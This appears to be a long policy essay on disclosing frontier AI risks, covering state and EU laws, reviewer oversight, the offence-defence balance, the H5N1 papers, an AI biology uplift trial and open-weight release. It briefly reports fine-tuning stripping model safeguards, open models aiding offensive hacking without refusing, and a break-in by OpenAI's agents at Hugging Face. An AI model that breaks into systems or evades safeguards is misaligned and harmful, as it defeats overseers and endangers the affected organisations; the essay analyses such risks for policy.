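California's SB 53 followed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It adopted much of this approach, including public safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In the example, the public would learn about the biological test in outline. The developer could redact these documents on grounds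 the act allows, such as trade secrets and public safety, but would have to justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This comes close to Thompson's rule. Elected legislators openly adopted the grounds for secrecy, and a reader can see that the developer has removed something and roughly why. The summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the state in confidence also come close, because the statute makes their existence public. But a developer must explain a redaction only as far as the reasons for it permit, and the developer is the first to judge how far that is. The act also does not require the developer to show anyone the original. The state's attorney general might obtain it in an investigation, but only after something had raised suspicion.

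The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq.

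An independent audit may be the most direct check on a redacted report, but neither California nor New York requires one. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in a few states were already considering audits, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 focuses on them. An auditor could read the unredacted account of the biological test and tell the public whether the published summary was fair, without the full account being released to everyone. The audit's value would depend on who pays the auditor and whether the auditor can test the model or only inspect paperwork.

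The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for the regulator to receive more detail than the public. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter give a full report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, by the time the model goes on the market. They also publish a summary that leaves out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

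Of these arrangements, the European one most closely resembles the table above, at least for the public and the regulator. It too has a loophole, because companies promise to publish the summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, so they could argue that a report to the AI Office is enough.

### Who watches the vetted few

The officials who keep a secret usually decide how harmful its disclosure would be, because critics cannot judge the harm without knowing the secret. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, considers this a structural flaw in proposals such as Thompson's and compares it to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Even giving reasons for a secret can be harmful, and the same officials decide whether it would be, so the reasons they give are likely to be too general to dispute. For half a century, American governments refused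 to reveal even the total spent on intelligence, arguing that this would expose sources and methods.

A developer could do the same by marking half a page "redacted for public safety". Chinen advises asking hard questions of anyone who relies on secrecy and discounting the argument heavily when the answers are poor. This is sensible in particular cases, but Sagar points out that citizens cannot be sceptical as a general policy. They authorised secrecy because they accepted that some information must stay hidden, so it would be contradictory to ignore a claim only because its evidence is secret.

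The usual remedy is outside review. Bruno suggests that a competent third party could read the confidential details and then publicly certify whether an agency's practice is sound. Trusting the reviewer is a smaller problem than trusting the agency, but he admits that this moves the dilemma without removing it. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes what can go wrong with parliamentary committees that oversee intelligence services. They meet in private, so no one sees whether they are lenient. Members of the governing party may be reluctant to embarrass a minister. The committees also depend on the agencies for information and may receive only what supports the agencies' existing plans.

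Vetted AI researchers would face similar pressures, and perhaps stronger ones. Few people can assess a biological test of a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. A researcher whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism, and evaluators' contracts with developers can limit what they say. A reviewer who has spent months with a company's staff may also come to see the risks as they do.

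Studies of intelligence oversight suggest some precautions. Germany rotates the chair of its oversight committee between the majority and minority parties, so that people with an interest in finding abuses have a turn in charge. For AI, this would mean including reviewers who gain nothing from the developer's success, such as researchers chosen by consumer groups or critics of the industry. Heidi Kitrosser, a legal scholar cited in the 2018 article, recommends a group large enough to understand the material and influence decisions but small enough to limit leaks. She would also let a small group vote to share information with a larger one. Her committees might have the power to demand documents, which would matter even more with a company than with a government department. A regulator could also stop developers from choosing the researchers and guarantee that nobody loses access for publishing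 a critical finding.

The public would still have to trust people it did not choose. This is common in democracies, where voters do not select judges' clerks or aircraft inspectors. But anyone can see whether aircraft crash, while most citizens cannot independently tell whether a biological safeguard works until it fails. Bruno mentions circular oversight, in which one institution watches a second, which watches a third, which watches the first. This removes the need for a final guardian whom everyone trusts, although the three could still share a mistaken view. Having elected officials appoint the reviewers would give voters some indirect control but would also expose the reviewers to party politics.

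According to the 2018 article, publishing secrets afterwards comes too late to stop a bad policy, while a committee can act in time. Delayed disclosure would still give reviewers a further reason to be careful. Those who approve the safeguards in the example would know that a later panel, or eventually the public, would compare their judgement with the transcripts and with what the model went on to do. This works only if the transcripts still exist. SB 53 lets a developer destroy the unredacted text after five years, which may be before anyone has had a reason to ask for it.

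## Does publishing hazardous details help attackers more than defenders?

A developer that redacts a report for public safety is claiming that the missing passage would help attackers more than defenders. Checking that claim starts with the disclosure's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what attackers can already do. Publishing instructions that are available in any university library adds almost no risk, however deadly the result, while publishing the one step that most people fail at may add a great deal. Marginal risk does not cover every reason for secrecy, since publishing test questions can spoil a test without helping attackers.

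The idea is easy to misuse. Suppose ten laboratories hold the same dangerous finding. Each can correctly say that its paper will add almost nothing if the other nine publish, and all ten may publish for that reason. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore advise researchers to ignore what other scientists would publish anyway and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. It still matters what attackers could discover for themselves or learn from one another. Anthropic partly guards against the same mistake by requiring its board and trustees to approve any case that relies heavily on marginal risk.

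### What tips the balance

The AI governance researchers Shevlane and Dafoe took the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means how easy attacking is compared with defending. They applied it to knowledge and asked what makes a published finding more useful to one side than the other.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight is most useful to strong groups that had narrowly missed it, while working code is most useful to people who could not have written it.

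Defenders gain most from a warning when a system has many hidden weaknesses and they could not have guessed which one mattered. They learn little from a warning about the single obvious way to misuse a technology. Even a useful warning helps only if someone finds a remedy and persuades people to adopt it.

Nearly all of these factors favour publishing software flaws. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. Biology can be much less favourable to publishing. Scientists have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and if a new virus were as difficult to vaccinate against, knowing how to make it would help an attacker far more than a doctor.

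But the speed of repair varies within each field. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication may be justified when researchers could develop an effective treatment in a reasonable time. Their example of a hard-to-fix flaw outside biology is a weakness in master-key locks, which a computer security researcher published in 2003. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Locksmiths, who were used to keeping such weaknesses quiet, accused him of irresponsibility.

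The effect of publishing a hazardous detail depends heavily on the fix, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers make 50 attempts each year and 2 per cent succeed, an average of one success a year. Publishing the detail raises the success rate to 2.4 per cent, but it also lets defenders develop a fix, which arrives after three months and cuts the rate to 1.2 per cent.

| What happens | Calculation | Expected successes in the first year |
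|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes and nobody fixes anything | 50 × 2% | 1.00 |
| Publication, with a fix after three months | 12.5 × 2.4% + 37.5 × 1.2% | 0.75 |
| Publication, with no fix available | 50 × 2.4% | 1.20 |
| Private warning to defenders, with a fix after three months | 12.5 × 2% + 37.5 × 1.2% | 0.70 |

With these figures, publication reduces harm in the first year if the fix takes less than eight months. The case for publication improves over a longer period because the fix keeps working. Even if defenders needed a full year, the lower success rate would make up for the extra attacks by the middle of the second year. That reasoning suits bank fraud, where losses in one year can be set against savings in the next, but not an engineered pandemic, where a single early success could outweigh all the harm prevented later.

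Most of these inputs are hard to measure. Attackers do not report their failures, so the number of attempts is uncertain even for common crimes, and the success rate for a catastrophe that has never happened is a guess. The assumed rise from 2 to 2.4 per cent means one extra success every five years, which would be hard to detect by counting attacks. The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 50, but publicity might attract more, and an increase of a third would cancel the whole benefit of the three-month fix. Defenders have a long record only of repair times, and mainly for software.

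### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

The last row of the table shows why software researchers usually warn the maker first and publish once the maker has had time to repair the flaw. This practice is called coordinated disclosure or responsible disclosure, and Tang recommends it for AI under the second name. The delay keeps the details from attackers while they would be most useful. The prospect of publication puts pressure on the maker, who might ignore the flaw if the finder promised permanent silence. In the example, a private warning does slightly better than immediate publication, at 0.70 against 0.75, but the figure would return to 1.00 if the maker then did nothing, so the deadline matters more than the secrecy.

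Computer security specialists criticise "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. If ignorance is the only protection, a single leak or discovery removes it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued in 2004 that software flaws are difficult to keep secret and that programmers who learn of them improve the code. He thought an army had much less reason to publish the positions of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders. Shapiro and Siegel, whose 2010 work Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss, found that whether a government should publish weaknesses in nuclear power plants depends on how likely terrorists are to know them already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and repair more.

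The criticism of obscurity is persuasive where defenders have a better alternative, such as rewriting their code. They cannot rewrite the biology of a virus that attackers have learned to make. Lewis and colleagues concede that security by obscurity "may be unreliable" but add that "its opposite may be even worse".

AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary of software security in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. A team at the University of Washington published code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study the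 threat.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software vulnerabilities misled both sides of the debate, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects artificial voices might catch some of these calls, but companies would have to monitor conversations to use it, and it would sometimes flag real people. A developer that has released a model's weights also cannot force every user to install a correction.

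"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of the cases where misuse is possible, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It reasons from examples and does not measure how often this happens. It considers only security, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and greater civilian control over science. It also notes that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A small gain for attackers therefore does not settle whether to publish, because it has to be weighed against those benefits.

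Software may be losing some of its advantage. If models such as Anthropic's Mythos find flaws faster than people can fix them, the three months in the example could become much longer. But attackers with similar models could also find the same flaws on their own, which would make secrecy less useful.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had already tried to publish a finding without its hazardous details during the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu research. Two laboratories had worked with ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed their papers and favored a form of tiered access. According to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, all 23 members voted that December to recommend that *Science* and *Nature* remove key parts of the papers and that only researchers who needed those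 parts receive them.

The board's members explained their advice in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences. They still wanted the general conclusion published, so that governments could prepare in case such a virus evolved naturally. The journals and researchers agreed to the advice, which was not binding, but *Science* asked the government for a written plan to supply the details to every responsible scientist who requested them.

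In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under strict security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". No system existed for sharing the details confidentially with health laboratories around the world, and setting one up would have required agreement on who could receive them, who governed access and who was liable for leaks. Redaction would also have hidden little, because the techniques were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what was missing. The participants accepted that health officials needed the results for surveillance.

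The group preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public. Holtcamp attributes the call for publication to all 22 participants. However, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, from the American infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that two did not support it. They were Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

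The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing the paper from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the paper from Ron Fouchier's laboratory, on condition that he clarify some of the science first.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) includes both the majority and dissenting opinions. The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because none of the altered viruses seemed both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating on influenza if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus probably had both properties. They also doubted the benefits of publication,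 because they thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread, and attention to laboratory mutations might distract scientists from more important ones in nature. Both journals published the studies in full in May and June.

Supporters of publication saw the reversal as correcting a mistake. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports that Fouchier said the revised paper made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets. The editor of *Science* praised the board for being willing to reconsider.

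Michael Osterholm, a member who remained opposed, blamed the process. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes a letter in which he complained that members had heard a "one-sided" account of the risks and benefits. He saw a bias towards getting the government out of its dilemma, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), it replied that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Even if the agenda was fair, an agency that pays for research is badly placed to organise the review of whether it is safe to publish.

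Kenneth Berns, another board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. He said officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. If he is right, the reversal is only weak evidence that the details were safe, because the board had lost its alternative to full publication, though it may also have lowered its estimate of the hazard.

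Later events can't settle the question either. Suppose publication doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The chance of fourteen years without an attack would still be about 97 per cent, compared with almost 99 per cent without publication.

### What a laboratory trial found

An experiment can measure a part of marginal risk that we cannot learn from history. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for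 dangerous requests. The group without AI was the baseline, because an attacker would have the internet anyway.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily arise by chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before failing.

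Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They estimated the probability that AI helped at all at about 85 per cent.

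The trial was better at ruling out a very large effect than at detecting a modest one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore neither proves that AI gives novices no help nor establishes the estimate of 1.42.

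The difficulty of the physical work seems to explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA design task, and novices may not know enough to notice the errors. A trained biologist could notice more of them and might gain more, so a trial of novices is weak evidence about people nearer the Goldilocks zone. The developer's test in the earlier invented example would have missed the physical difficulties because volunteers wrote plans for biologists to mark.

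The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would stop many real attackers. However, it used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They note that specialised biological AI tools released since the trial make fewer errors, and that people are getting better at using AI.

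Hong and colleagues also had to decide whether publishing the study was too risky. A panel of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risk and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, each had a representative on the panel.

### Restricting hazardous biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes restricting some of the biological data from which AI models learn. The framework would protect only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse, treating it like sensitive health records, and leave most data open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed it, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

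*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts datasets into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how far the data might give an AI model worrying abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers the finished tools. It proposes ranking them by risk, setting criteria for legitimate users and verifying that people meet those criteria.

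Earlier surveys of biological research suggest that the restricted class could be small. Holtcamp describes one in which reviewers screened 3,444 summaries of research funded by the National Institutes of Health and flagged 2.9 per cent as potentially open to misuse. In another, reviewers initially flagged 1.6 per cent of 734 registered projects, but after a closer look decided that none would produce anything readily usable to harm the public. These figures come from 2004 to 2009 and concern research projects, so they are only a rough guide to datasets that might train an AI model.

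Controls on data would do most for data that scientists have not yet produced or published, because nobody can recall copies already online. They would also need an institution, missing in 2012, that could quickly decide who had a legitimate need for the material and send it to them securely. Both the majority and the minority of the American board had called for such a mechanism.

An outbreak would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a March post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals, considers how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Laboratories need the genetic sequence of a new virus to start on tests and vaccines, so a delay of weeks while officials checked credentials could lead to many deaths. Officials could lift the limits in an emergency,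 but they would have to decide to do so while they still knew little about the virus.

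## Should model weights be released?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later withdraw them, because everyone who downloaded them keeps a working copy. Open-weight release is therefore harder to settle by trial and error than most questions about disclosure. Officials who restrict a dataset, for example, can lift the restriction in an emergency.

### What a person can do with the weights

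Most people use a model through its developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers. The developer can screen and record requests, close accounts, or change the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without the developer's involvement. They can keep confidential data in-house, study the model's internal activity, and use the same version for years. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

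The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to model weights.

Releasing a model's weights discloses only part of how it was made. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers often call a model "open" while keeping its training data and code to themselves. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model or check what it learned from. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so outsiders learn about the model mainly by experimenting on it.

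Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training with small changes that standard tests often missed. Licences offer little protection. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models even though Meta forbade military use.

### The statement of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the fullest recent case for release, which is available on Microsoft's website. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The companies do not mention China in the statement. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give start-ups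 and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

The signatories argue that open weights let a small organisation build on an advanced model without training its own, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. On safety, they say closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace.

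These arguments gained some support in June, when the US government told Anthropic to restrict exports of its Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended access worldwide while it worked out what the order meant, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. Anyone who had built a product on those models lost access to them at once, which could not have happened with downloaded weights.

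In July, while Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on a commercial provider's model blocked its work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports. This is good evidence that crude safeguards can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence for releasing model weights, since a closed model that exempted verified incident responders would have worked just as well.

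The statement began with 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and Mozilla. Most of the signatories are businesses with something to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models. Signing did not commit anyone to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign and still keep their best models closed. Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading companies' support was genuine. It had met OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the day before the statement appeared, and reported that he made it clear he opposed a ban without quite saying so.

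Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026) observed that Anthropic had argued much the same case in June, when the government's order affected its own product.

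Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to deliver even in the best case. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

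Amodei also thinks the debate misses the main danger, which is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army, which a ban on downloads would not prevent. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, though they accept legal action against unlawful copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute too, because distillation lets competitors learn from models it spent a great deal to train.

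### The loss of monitoring and the alternative of structured access

A closed model's safeguards also fail, as Astra's sometimes did in OpenAI's own tests, but the developer can add filters, detect and close suspicious accounts, and fix a weakness for every user at once. AISI explains that monitoring, screening and bans depend on control over access, so a developer cannot apply them everywhere once the weights are public. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which people with the weights can often reverse easily.

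Safeguards on recent open models have been weak even before anyone alters the models. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, assisted with offensive tasks without refusing in British and American government tests.

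Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on the offence-defence balance, has proposed a compromise called structured access. The developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model, but limits what they can do with it, including altering or copying it. A chatbot is a simple example. A more permissive version could let a researcher run an experiment on the developer's computers, observe the model's internal activity, and take away the results without a copy of the model.

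Structured access would meet much of the demand for independent research, but researchers would depend on the company they were studying. The company could deny them access, monitor what its critics were testing, or retire the version they were studying. A regulator could forbid some of these practices. Structured access is less useful for local adaptation, since a hospital that may not send patients' records to an outside company's computers needs a copy of the model on its own.

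### How long withholding lasts

If open models soon match closed ones, keeping a particular model's weights private only delays the spread of its capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better.

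"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the simulated comparisons that Epoch uses to allow for uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, a difference small enough that the two could be equally capable. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

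Epoch thinks even its method may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models.

AISI measured only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on long, multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. On one network, which requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

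Other measurements have given similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. In October, its successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Estimated lag |
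|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability across many tests | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2 and 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 and more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

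The figures show no clear trend. AISI's lag for hacking narrowed after standing at six to ten months for most of 2025, while Epoch's general lag widened slightly from an earlier average of three months.

An average can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large gains that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had shown in April. Kimi K3 had not matched those gains by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American institutes ran before the planned release of the model's weights. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes still judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended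 company systems by itself, once someone had directed it and given it initial access.

### What a few months are worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. How much the lag helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose an organisation using a closed model finds and repairs half of its remaining serious flaws every three months. About 40 per cent would be left after four months and 20 per cent after seven, so the three extra months would halve what an attacker could still exploit. If it took a year to repair half its flaws, about 79 per cent would remain after four months and 67 per cent after seven. The delay would then help far less, and hospitals that run old equipment may be closer to this case.

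Fixes also protect only the users who install them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders therefore lose the part of their preparation time between writing a fix and delivering it.

A delay of a few months would help much less against a biological threat, if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. It might be long enough to improve screening of DNA orders, but hardly long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities, so its figures can't be used to estimate how long the delay would be for biological ones.

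Open models lag behind the leading closed models partly because closed developers withhold their weights. If those developers published their weights on the day of release, the lag would disappear, and defenders would lose the time that the measured delay now gives them.

### Theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights escapes the developer's monitoring as completely as someone who downloads an open model. The theft brings the public no benefit in return, because a government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself. Independent researchers could not study it, and defenders might not know that an opponent had it. The July statement cites breaches as a reason not to assume that closed models are safe. Amodei quotes a warning by Vice President Vance that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes.

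The risk of theft only partly weakens the case for secrecy, because a theft by one well-funded government would not give the model to ordinary criminals, whereas publication would. Still, a developer cannot count on keeping the weights secret for the whole lag. If thieves had a 20 per cent chance of taking the weights in any given year, they would have about an 11 per cent chance of doing so within a six-month lag, and the chance would be higher for a developer with poor security. Outsiders can roughly judge this risk from the security descriptions that California requires large developers to publish.

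Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without having its weights. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. It may copy some abilities better than others, and The Decoder offers this as one explanation for Kimi K3's wide gap on hacking.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. A frontier model that crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go to credentialed researchers, who could download it under security rules like those of the UK Biobank, a large store of medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. The paper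 acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

Suppose a company has built a model that drafts medical notes in forty languages and is also good at programming. Tests show that its hacking ability is about five months ahead of any open model. Rural clinics with poor internet connections would benefit most from open release, since they could run the model on their own machines. Attackers would also get its hacking ability five months early. Under the proposal, the company would have to show that it could effectively reduce this risk, and it probably could not.

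A developer might offer downloads to 60 vetted universities and hospitals. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 per cent over a year and 12 per cent over five months. A single leak would amount to open release, because once someone posted the weights online, anyone could download them. Vetted downloads are therefore reasonable for a model that others will soon match, but a poor way to contain one that would be dangerous for many years. Medical data is a poor comparison here, because a leaked health record mainly harms the person it describes.

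The sandbox would avoid such leaks, but the rural clinics could not use it offline. The company might instead try to remove the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues discuss this technique, called unlearning, but doubt whether it yet resists people who try to train the ability back in. The tests should therefore cover what the model can do after someone has modified it.

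The company could also wait five months and publish the model once open competitors had caught up. That plan would rely on the marginal risk being low by then, and the competitors might have released their models without any tests. Özcan and colleagues give a real example of inconsistent standards. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open R1 scored better on general benchmarks and came with few constraints. They acknowledge that the benchmarks and Anthropic's tests measured different things. Even so, one careful company can do little if another publishes an equally dangerous model, which is why Amodei says that testing would have to include China to be effective.

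### Who received the cyber-capable models of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI used a narrower kind of structured access in 2026 for models with unusual hacking ability. Besides its launch partners, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain critical software. This choice makes sense for repairing flaws, because one fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including people without access to the model. OpenAI had only a handful of partners because it wanted to keep Astra's strongest hacking abilities from attackers, but that does little to explain why it chose one trustworthy defender over another.

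The companies chose the recipients themselves, and nothing in their announcements suggests that the public had any formal part in the decision. The choice affects competition as well as security, because a security firm with access can offer customers something its competitors cannot. A water company outside the programme has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its systems. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in defensive cybersecurity, so its most useful partners might be its best customers.

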